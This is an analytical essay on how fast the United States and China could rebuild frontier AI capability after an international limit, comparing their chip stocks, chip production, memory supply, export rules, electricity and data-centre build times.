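# Unequal speed in rebuilding frontier AI: the United States, China and the stability of limits

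## What is reconstitution speed, and why does a difference between rivals matter?

Reconstitution is the rebuilding of a capability that an agreement between states had halted, reduced or dismantled. The term comes from the debate over nuclear disarmament, where strategists asked how soon a state without warheads could rebuild them. The same question arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, because several research groups have proposed that the United States and China jointly slow or stop its development. No such agreement exists. If the two governments did sign one, each would keep some ability to resume development, and those abilities would probably differ. Each side would at least guess who could return to the frontier sooner, and that guess would affect whether it signed and how it behaved afterwards.

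### What an agreement leaves behind

In the 1970s, when people asked whether India had the bomb, the economist Thomas Schelling compared the question to asking whether Switzerland had an army. Switzerland did not really have one, he said, but could have one the day after it decided to. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, recalled that people cared less about whether India had a finished weapon in store than about whether it had the expertise, staff and laboratories to make one when it chose. He thought the useful answer was a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce and by when. If a world without nuclear weapons must also lack the means of making them, no such world is possible.

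An AI agreement would leave much behind in the same way. It can stop a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, and take machines out of service, but it cannot make engineers forget how they built the last model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict through *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Those people, and the chips, factories, power, money and institutions that a state retains, make up its latent base, meaning whatever it could turn back to frontier AI.

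*Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) distinguishes states that deliberately keep a capacity to rebuild as a hedge from states that have one merely because their civilian industry is advanced. In AI, a large part of the latent base would be unplanned. A treaty could forbid governments to keep restart plans, but it could hardly forbid the electricity grid. The difference in rebuilding speed would therefore persist even if both governments sincerely gave up any thought of rebuilding.

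The first American plan for controlling atomic energy had to deal with such an inequality. In 1946 the plants that had made the first bombs were all in the United States. According to Ford, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report predicted that other countries would find little security in this, and that some would respond with secret programmes of their own. Its proposal, which was never carried out, was to spread the dangerous plants across several countries under an international authority, so that a state that seized the plants on its soil would gain no lasting advantage over others that could do the same.

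### Time to rebuild and today's lead

Reconstitution time is the number of months a state needs, from the decision to rebuild, to reach a stated level of AI capability. If each state only has to regain its own former level, the weaker one has the easier task, so a fair comparison uses the same target for both, such as the level of the world's best model on the day the agreement is signed. If a mild limit leaves existing models running, the leader never loses that level, so the sensible target is the next generation of models.

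Reconstitution speed differs from the present lead in model quality. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Both figures apply when at least one side is still developing AI at full speed.

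Even a lead of that ordinary kind can be measured in more than one way. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a formal model of a leading and a following country, Gan (2026) distinguishes the calendar lag (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from the catch-up time (how long the leader could halt and still be ahead). In the model's illustrative scenario, a calendar lag of 6 months corresponds to a catch-up time of 12 months, because the follower makes most of its early progress by absorbing the leader's discoveries and has fewer left to absorb as the gap closes.

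Reconstitution time is how long a state would take to recover what an agreement removed. A state that is ahead now can be slower to rebuild than its rival. For example, a state might lead because it has the best researchers and buys its chips abroad. If it lost those chips and access to its foreign supplier, it might need years to recover. A rival half a year behind in models, but with working chip factories at home, would recover first.

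A single number of months also leaves out how each state's computing capacity would grow over time, which Schelling's schedule would show. One state might assemble a modest computing cluster within weeks from reserve stock and then stall, while another starts slowly and ends up building far more. Which one rebuilds faster depends on how much computing the stated level requires.

### Four depths of limit

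The depth of a limit is how much it takes away. The shallowest kind halts training but leaves the chips with their owners. Finke's paper considers a similar limit, a cap on the computing power used to train a model, and assumes that the signatories cannot switch off one another's machines. They then keep to the terms mainly because breaking them would damage their reputations. A state that wants to resume training needs a decision, a team and enough time for the training run.

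A halt of this sort can get easier to reverse the longer it lasts. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as algorithms improve, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls each year to a third of its previous level. At that rate, if research continued during a two-year halt, reaching the old frontier would take about a ninth of the original computation. This is one reason their draft restricts research as well as training.

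A deeper limit leaves the chips intact but monitors or locks them. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetical operations and allow clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor.) Plan A, a scenario from the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, is similar; Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it as a proposal for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. Each country's auditors would be stationed in the other's data centres. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research group Forethought, the plan would also put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and the chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the rival.

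Monitoring chips slows rebuilding much less than locking them does. An owner recovers a monitored chip the day it expels the inspectors, but it may never recover a chip that needs the rival's permission to run and sits in a building the rival can bomb.

The next step down is to destroy the chips. A state then has to manufacture new ones, with whatever factories, buildings and power supply it kept. Forethought doubts that this alone would delay a state for long, because in the heavily automated economy that Plan A imagines, a country with intact chip plants could soon replace the lost chips. Forethought also points out that a cheating state could copy its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) before its data centres were destroyed, which would give it a head start in rebuilding.

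The deepest limit also shuts down chip production. Scher and colleagues suggest that if existing chips and the supply chain were both lost, a country might need "a decade or more" to build the necessary infrastructure. This is a judgement without a calculation behind it, and they do not propose such a limit themselves. Still, it is hard to dispute that losing the supply chain would slow rebuilding. A limit on production also has a practical advantage over milder ones, because a handful of plants make virtually all high-end AI chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore rates tracking new chips as considerably easier than tracking chips that firms have already sold.

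A treaty that scrapped most chips could rank as deep on a scale that counts only equipment and still be fairly shallow. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that where AI systems able to automate AI research already exist, a state might break out very quickly even with limited computing power. To prevent this, countries might have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, and nobody has a good way to verify that every copy is gone.

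### The binding input

A state that rebuilds needs chips, buildings to house them, electricity, money and people, and it can work on most of these at the same time. The slowest of them, called the binding input, therefore sets the reconstitution time. A government that has chips in a warehouse but nowhere to install them must wait for construction, and more chips would not help. Finke, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, gives about 4 months for the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far and 12 months for the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale.

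The input that most slows rebuilding depends on how far the shutdown went. After a halt to training alone, the chips and power are still in place, so the main constraints are probably the research teams and the length of the training run. If the chips have been locked, the constraint is access to them. If the chips are gone, the bottleneck is likely factory output, or power and construction if the factories are quick. If the factories are gone too, a state has to start with the machines that make chips, and abundant electricity does not help for years.

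The lead in rebuilding could therefore pass from one country to the other as limits deepen, as Forethought's reading of Plan A illustrates. In that scenario, which is not a forecast, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040. Both countries also keep some chips in protected storage, in the proportions that held before the deal, so the American stock is ten times the Chinese one. If each side destroyed the other's data centres, the United States would restart with far more chips. Yet Forethought finds it very plausible that China would end up dominant, because of its industrial strength. China may be better able to make new chips, even though it has fewer in storage.

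### Breakout, open withdrawal and the response window

A state can leave an agreement through a breakout or an open withdrawal. In a breakout, it secretly advances beyond the limit, hoping to gain a decisive advantage before its rival can respond. In an open withdrawal, it announces that it is leaving and rebuilds in plain view. Inspection helps against a breakout but does not prevent an open withdrawal, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge of their own verification scheme.

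Treaties usually deal with open withdrawal by requiring notice. Finke recommends 4 months for an AI agreement, which is short for a treaty. In one survey of 86 agreements, about 28 per cent had a similar or shorter period. Finke based the figure on data-centre construction times and on the case of an outside country that suddenly acquires enough chips to match the signatories. It was not meant for a contest between the two leading powers. If one of them needs much longer than 4 months to rebuild, the notice period will give it little protection.

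Against a breakout, what counts is the response window, the time in which the other side can still detect a secret advance and answer it before it becomes decisive. In Gan's model the follower's secret advance becomes decisive when it reaches the frozen frontier. The window is therefore the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart:

response window = catch-up time − restart delay

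The catch-up window can shrink during a pause even if neither side cheats. In Gan's illustrative calibration, installed computing power doubles every six months during the pause, and the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. An inspection system that finds a violation within ten months would be adequate at the start but too slow a year later. The window shrinks because the agreement freezes models but lets installed computing power grow. Forethought has the same worry about Plan A. A limit that also stopped chip production would remove this cause of shrinkage, which is an argument for deeper limits regardless of which side is faster.

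### Nine months against fifteen

Suppose state A needs 9 months to rebuild and state B needs 15. The table shows when each reaches the frontier, counting from the month the first one starts.

| Who starts first | Delay before the other starts | A arrives | B arrives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | none | month 9 | month 15 | A alone for 6 months |
| B, in secret | 6 months | month 15 | month 15 | a tie |
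| B, in secret | 10 months | month 19 | month 15 | B alone for 4 months |
| A, in secret | 6 months | month 9 | month 21 | A alone for 12 months |

If B starts rebuilding first, A can still finish first, provided it notices B's project, decides to respond and starts work in less than 6 months. If A takes longer than that, B finishes first. Secrecy helps both sides, but B needs it just to catch up, while A can use it to extend a lead it would have anyway.

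A deeper limit can lengthen both rebuilding times, and it can also change the difference between them. If it added 24 months to both times, making them 33 and 39, the difference would still be 6 months, so A would still have to start less than 6 months after B to finish first. But B would have to hide its project for more than three years to complete it unnoticed, which would give other governments longer to find it and apply pressure. If the deeper limit instead destroyed whatever had let A rebuild faster, the gap might close or reverse, and A could lose the lead it expected to have when it signed.

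A might use its advantage to defect. If the agreement is going to collapse anyway, A would prefer that it collapse into a race A wins, and in a crisis A may defect before it knows whether the agreement will hold. (Schelling's fear of a rush to rearm is a related argument.) B can foresee this, which gives it reason to refuse the agreement or cheat early. The opposite prediction is that A accepts deeper limits than B would, because A can recover in time if B cheats. Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist, held some version of both views. Ford quotes him warning in 1960 that a side with a "greater ability to rearm" might feel compelled to stop the race by stopping its opponent, and arguing in the 1980s that a nation able to react quickly to violations could accept arms agreements more safely.

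## How quickly could each country restore its supply of AI chips?

A country would rely mostly on its installed chips after a shallow limit and on new production after a deep one. The United States has a large lead over China in installed chips and a larger one in new production. But most of that production takes place in Taiwan, with Dutch machines and South Korean memory. China makes weaker chips, and far fewer of them, but it depends less on foreign factories.

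### Installed chips

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's count is about 20 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Applied to a world stock of 17 to 20 million, those shares give the United States 12 to 14 million H100-equivalents and China 1.7 to 2 million. These figures are rough because the shares and the totals cover slightly different periods. The totals are also uncertain, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a margin of about 1.5 times in either direction.

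ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a more detailed count for China, adding up the chips by how Chinese firms got them.

| Route | Median, in H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese firms | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
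| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk is confident of the total only to within an order of magnitude, but a separate estimate based on the needs of China's models came to nearly the same number. Without the rented chips, the total is about 1.8 million, which agrees well with the 10 per cent share.

The number of smuggled chips is one of the least certain parts of the count of China's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines indictments and press reports about chips leaving the legal trade with reports about chips on sale from dealers inside China. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power. Inspectors monitoring or destroying chips under an agreement would need an inventory,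 and nobody has one for smuggled chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) likewise treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds.

The million H100-equivalents that Chinese firms rent abroad, many of them in South-East Asia, are even less certain, mainly because China does not control the data centres. In a crisis, the host governments or the American companies involved could cut the connection. According to ChinaTalk, transmission delays probably rule these chips out for large-scale training, but that seems doubtful, since the chips in a training run have to be near one another, not near the engineers. Excluding these chips, China can rely on about 1.8 million H100-equivalents for a restart, rather than 2.8 million.

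Training a frontier model also takes many chips in one place. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 in early 2028. China's stock is also a mixture of slow Nvidia chips designed for export, fast smuggled ones and several kinds of Chinese chip, which would be hard to combine in a single training run.

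These totals go out of date quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In a comparison of Huawei with Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei about 880,000. Nvidia's output alone would exceed the world stock just described. Its lead over Huawei in output is therefore around 25 to one, compared with an American lead in stock of around seven to one. If most of the new chips continue to go to American data centres, the lead in stock will grow for as long as the two governments put off an agreement.

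### From design to finished chip

An AI chip package combines one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the data. A base layer of very dense wiring connects them. In its model of Huawei's production, Epoch AI assumes that a finished chip takes five months from the start of the wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes many dies at once. Nvidia's packages are more complicated, so they probably don't take much less time to make. A plant that reopened at full capacity on the first day would therefore deliver almost nothing for months, unless it had a stock of half-finished wafers.

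Neither country depends on the other for chip design. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are American. China has Huawei and about ten smaller designers, which together account for a little over a fifth of the domestic computing power in ChinaTalk's count. But the designs differ greatly in quality. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, has roughly half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend on paper. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive at connecting chips into large systems. Huawei plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips this year, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. It is unclear how much of the gap this closes in practice, because distant chips in such a system have to share connections.

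Chip designs would survive almost any agreement because engineers could keep copies, but the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on wafers might not. The densest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The United States therefore also relies on a foreign supplier, though a friendly one, while export controls keep EUV machines out of China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which lowers output and raises costs. Epoch AI expects no Chinese substitute for EUV until after 2030, and expects SMIC to get no further than a process equivalent to 5 nanometres (nm) before then. (A smaller number means denser transistors.) Its production estimates are based on wafers and memory. They do not cover how long Chinese plants could keep running on imported machines and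 stored spare parts if foreign firms stopped servicing the machines. After a breakdown in relations between the two countries, that could matter more than the date of the first Chinese EUV machine.

The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* puts Taiwan's share of advanced AI-chip fabrication in 2025 at about 90 per cent, South Korea's at 6, the United States' at 3 and China's at 1. This is a data vendor's estimate with no published method, and new American capacity may already have made it out of date. Insurance Journal (2026) puts Taiwan's share of all the most advanced logic chips, not only those for AI, at 62 per cent. TSMC has one plant operating in the United States, in Arizona. The commentary *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* welcomes the plant but describes "a long road ahead" before it can replace manufacturing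 in Taiwan, because of problems with training, permits and the supply chain.

SMIC makes Huawei's newest chips on a 7 nm-class process with about half the transistor density of the TSMC process for Nvidia's coming Rubin chips. It also gets substantially fewer good dies from each wafer than TSMC does on an equivalent process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Huawei seems to have responded by using smaller dies, which are less likely to contain a defect. The Ascend 950 has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while Huawei's previous flagship had two of about 665, many of them reportedly from TSMC. SMIC aims to increase its 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and to reach half a million a month by 2030. It would have to do this without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography.

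High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the input that currently limits Huawei most. Nvidia buys about half of the world's HBM, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Chinese firms used to buy there too, and stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on Chinese producers, above all CXMT. CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. If we count only Chinese-made HBM for Huawei and allow for defects, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028.

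Huawei hopes that packaging, the last step, will make up for its older manufacturing process. It plans to double performance with each of the next two generations, and since SMIC's transistors will hardly get denser, most of the gain has to come from larger dies and more of them in each package. One bad part can ruin a whole package, so the plan depends on how reliably Huawei's packaging partners can work. Nvidia relies on TSMC for packaging too, and TSMC plans packages with more than twice the present area by 2028. The American share of 3 per cent covers only fabrication, and a die made in Arizona still needs memory and a packaging line before anyone can train a model on it.

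### How much of Huawei's output is Chinese

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's total depends heavily on where the memory comes from.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type than HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the old stockpile or from smugglers |
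| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei's chips with Chinese memory come to roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat more than half of its output. But most of them are 950PRs, which Huawei designed for reading a user's prompt, a task that works tolerably well with slow memory. For training, Huawei makes the 950DT, but it can produce only about 120,000 H100-equivalents of that chip this year with Chinese HBM. If a deep limit had removed China's existing chips in 2026 and the borders had then closed, the 950DT figure would be a better guide to how fast China could return to frontier training.

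Smuggling would help China, but not enough to change the ranking. Epoch AI considers an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese plants. Huawei's output that year would rise from about 1 million to 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

### What a war over Taiwan would change

These comparisons assume that TSMC keeps working for American customers, but a crisis serious enough to end an agreement could also be over Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum essay, argues that in a war one side or the other would probably destroy much of the island's chip industry. China would gain little from capturing what was left, because chipmaking depends so much on the engineers. Everyone would lose Taiwanese production, while Chinese plants would be hard to stop without bombing them.

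If WireScreen's shares are roughly right, losing Taiwan would leave the United States with no clear lead over China in chips made on its own soil. The American share, three per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output, is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than Huawei makes. South Korean plants could add perhaps twice that amount, and the United States would also need Korean memory. After a shallow limit, the United States would still have its installed chips, so it could lose TSMC and remain far ahead for some time. If the limit had scrapped most chips, it could not stay far ahead without TSMC, and China could slow its rebuilding by blockading Taiwan.

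China is also vulnerable. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a chip supply shock as the American economy. That figure covers all industries that use chips, and a government at war could reserve scarce chips for AI at the expense of industries such as car making. The exposure is more a reason for Beijing to avoid such a war than a measure of how quickly it could rebuild afterwards. A blockade of China could also cut off foreign parts and materials for its chip plants.

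America's dependence on allies matters even in peacetime, because a limit on chip production would have to bind TSMC, ASML and the Korean memory makers, and their governments would presumably join the agreement. To restart production, Washington would need those governments to withdraw as well, or at least to overlook the violation, whereas Beijing could give most of the necessary orders at home.

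### Export rules and the H200

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip of the older Hopper generation. Under the rule that followed in January 2026, officials consider each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions: shipments to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the government collects a 25 per cent tariff. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

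Few of these chips reached mainland China, mainly because of Beijing's restrictions. China's state planning commission approves each purchase individually. In January 2026 the country's three largest buyers received permission for more than 400,000 chips, but the first meaningful deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each. Beijing wanted companies to keep in Hong Kong most of the chips that the United States allowed them to buy, but the city cannot power so many, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. The 500,000 chips that Nvidia was reportedly holding for Chinese customers would need around 625 megawatts, and all of Hong Kong's data centres have about 581.

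By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a researcher who said that China had already been refusing most deliveries.

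The H200 chips in Hong Kong could help China restore its supply. An H200 has about the same rated speed as an H100, so 600,000 of them equal a third of China's installed stock, or about eight months of Huawei's output. They have fast memory and are well suited to training. They are on Chinese territory, and Beijing's own policy keeps them off the mainland. They would be left out of an agreement that counted only chips in operation. If they were still in Hong Kong when an agreement collapsed, Beijing could bring them in much faster than Huawei could make substitutes, although it would have to find buildings and power for them.

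In the same month, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced a rule to stop Chinese firms from renting computing power in foreign data centres to get around the limits on chip shipments (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals only about 750 H100s. The rule can also apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre if the centre later starts to serve such customers. Exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil need licences too, with an exception for some American-owned buyers, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)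 explains. If Washington enforces the rule, the million H100-equivalents that China rents abroad could shrink well before any agreement. China's Ministry of Commerce has promised countermeasures without naming them.

### Would the chokepoints last five to ten years?

A chokepoint is a production step, such as EUV lithography, that a few suppliers control and can close to a rival. An agreement on AI might have to last five or ten years, so it matters whether the Western chokepoints would last that long.

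There is good evidence that they will hold until about 2030. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until then, and expects Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM to stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that Huawei admits it cannot meet demand. The shortage also affects DeepSeek, China's best-known AI laboratory, if a leaked transcript that the company has not confirmed is genuine. According to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but had received 16,000, and that he expected the shortage to last around three years.

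*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, overstates Huawei's disadvantage when it claims that even a hundredfold increase in output by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's. For this to be true, Huawei would have to start from well under 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. That roughly fits Epoch's estimate for 2026 if one counts only chips with Chinese HBM. But Huawei's actual output multiplied by a hundred would be 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia makes this year.

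Chinese firms are replacing foreign chips faster than the production gap suggests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, measured by rated speed, largely because Nvidia's official exports stopped. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, a model it had adapted to Huawei's chips, and it now runs its services on them. Training on Chinese hardware is harder. DeepSeek tried it for an earlier model, R2, and had to go back to Nvidia even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* therefore expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least a few years, though it says they could train on Chinese ones at a higher cost. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by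 the delivery company Meituan that it has already trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is true, the remaining obstacle is mostly getting enough chips.

Huawei also says that its next chip, the Ascend 960, will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). Its longer-term answer to the lack of EUV is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of logic on top of each other. Epoch AI expects the first AI chip of this kind in 2030. Huawei already mass-produces a phone processor with LogicFolding and claims a 53.5 per cent gain in transistor density, according to *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. These are company claims, and success with a phone chip does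 not guarantee success with an AI chip, which is much larger and hotter. Still, they make it risky to assume that the present gap in density will last far into the 2030s.

So a duration of about four years has decent support, but ten years is little more than a guess. It is also unclear how much a lasting chokepoint would reassure the United States, because the forecasts compare Huawei with an Nvidia that keeps improving, whereas a state rebuilding after an agreement has to reach a fixed level. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but this single year of production would provide about as much computing power as the calculation above gives for the entire United States.

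An agreement that banned only AI chips might do little to prevent this. In 2026 HBM takes up about 9 per cent of CXMT's memory wafer capacity, and most of the rest goes to ordinary memory. CXMT could keep building plants to make memory for phones and computers throughout the agreement, then convert part of them to HBM when it ended.

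## How do energy supply and construction speed compare?

New chips need electricity, cooling and a building before they can be used to train AI models. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and expands its supply much faster, but the fastest-built AI data centres so far are American. How much either advantage would matter in a rebuild depends largely on whether the agreement left the old data centres standing.

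### Generating capacity

China had 3,890 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity at the end of 2025, 16 per cent more than a year earlier, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The increase of about 540 GW included 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, points out that at this rate China adds wind and solar capacity equal to that of the entire US grid every few years. In 2010 the two countries still generated about the same amount of electricity.

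China's generating capacity grew more slowly in 2026. pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026) reports only about 124 GW of solar additions in the first ten months. WAM's *China's installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026) puts total capacity at 4,160 GW at the end of October, up 10.9 per cent in a year. The percentages in that report imply that China added about 410 GW over the twelve months: some 190 GW of solar, 120 GW of wind and 100 GW from other sources. The additions from other sources matter most to a data centre, because they presumably consist mainly of plants that can run without sun or wind.

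Wind and solar made up 47 per cent of China's generating capacity at the end of 2025 but only 22 per cent of its output that year, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). A gigawatt of wind or solar therefore produces about a third as much electricity a year as a gigawatt of other capacity. Even allowing for this lower output, China adds far more capacity than AI could use.

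China also has spare capacity in its existing plants. Coal and gas generation fell in 2025 for the first time in a decade and was down another 0.1 per cent in the year through October 2026, according to The Business Times' *China’s fossil fuel power tips towards annual drop on green boom* (2026). Coal plants increasingly serve as a flexible reserve for wind and solar, so many of them could run for longer if the government wanted more power. How much more they could generate is harder to estimate. The average Chinese plant ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full output from January to October, 214 fewer than a year earlier, but part of that drop reflects the growing share of solar panels, which produce nothing at night.

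AI uses very little of this supply. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger data centre, the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that China could rely on for a restart would need about 5 GW, or roughly a thousandth of the country's generating capacity.

American utilities are more constrained. Electricity demand barely grew for two decades, and now data centres need large new connections all at once. The Institute for Progress cites a projection by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, that data centres will consume 9 to 17 per cent of US electricity in 2030, up from 4 to 5 per cent in 2024. It also cites a government review which found that a new transmission line takes about ten years to plan, permit and build. A press article, *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, reports that a typical solar, wind or battery project takes about five years and that the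 waiting list for gas turbines stretches into the early 2030s.

If those waiting times are right, most power plants the United States ordered on the day of a restart would be ready too late to affect it. The country would have to restart using electricity it already had, either by drawing on the old data centres' supply or by diverting power from other customers. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, Rhodium Group, 2026) rates China as the leader in energy, but the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing.

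### From an empty site to a running cluster

A data center developer starts with land and permits. It then needs electricity from the grid or its own generators. For a grid connection, the utility has to study whether its lines can carry the load, and it may have to build new ones. Transformers and switchgear bring the power down to a usable voltage and distribute it. Chillers or cooling towers remove the heat. Finally, technicians install, connect and test the server racks.

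This last step is fairly short. Epoch AI assumes that American sites start operating 150 days after the roof is finished, provided that power and cooling are ready by then. For one building at Horinger, it allows three months to install the servers.

Developers in a hurry often shorten the wait for power by generating it themselves. SpaceXAI, the owner of Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that gas is relatively cheap and available all day, and that gas plants are comparatively quick to build. But a company can build quickly only if it already has turbines on order. Because the waiting list is long, whoever held existing orders would have an advantage in a restart, unless the government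 reassigned those orders.

A halt to training would leave every part of this chain in place. If an agreement required the chips to be destroyed, the land, permits, grid connections, transformers and cooling would remain, and the owner would only have to install new chips. Making those chips would probably take longer than installing them.

The sites that would remain are large. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres, most of them in the United States, with a combined 15.7 GW of power for computing hardware alone. Filled with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, these sites could house about 18 million H100-equivalents, roughly four-fifths of what Nvidia will produce in 2026. Some halls might need new racks or different cooling first, but for perhaps a year after such a limit, American chip production could recover without much additional grid capacity.

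This would become less reliable the longer an agreement lasted. Owners would have little reason to maintain empty halls for five or ten years. A utility could promise the unused power to a factory, and idle gas turbines would sell easily while buyers faced a long wait for new ones. Negotiators who wanted rebuilding to be slow could also require the removal of cooling equipment and transformers. Inspectors can check for cooling equipment from above. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains that large chillers are hard to hide, and Epoch uses satellite images of them to estimate how much power a site can handle. For the same reason, a state could hardly build a new gigawatt-scale site in secret.

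### Measured build times

Finke's estimate of 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site matches the schedule that SpaceXAI, then called xAI, set for Colossus 2. Construction took somewhat longer. Workers began clearing land next to an existing building at the end of February 2025, and the first cluster was running by mid-October. Epoch AI's figures imply that total power, including cooling, passed 1 GW between early April and mid-June 2026, or 13 to 15 months after the start. In late 2025 Epoch AI put the range for the American sites it tracked at 1 to 3.6 years, using planned dates for sites that were still under construction.

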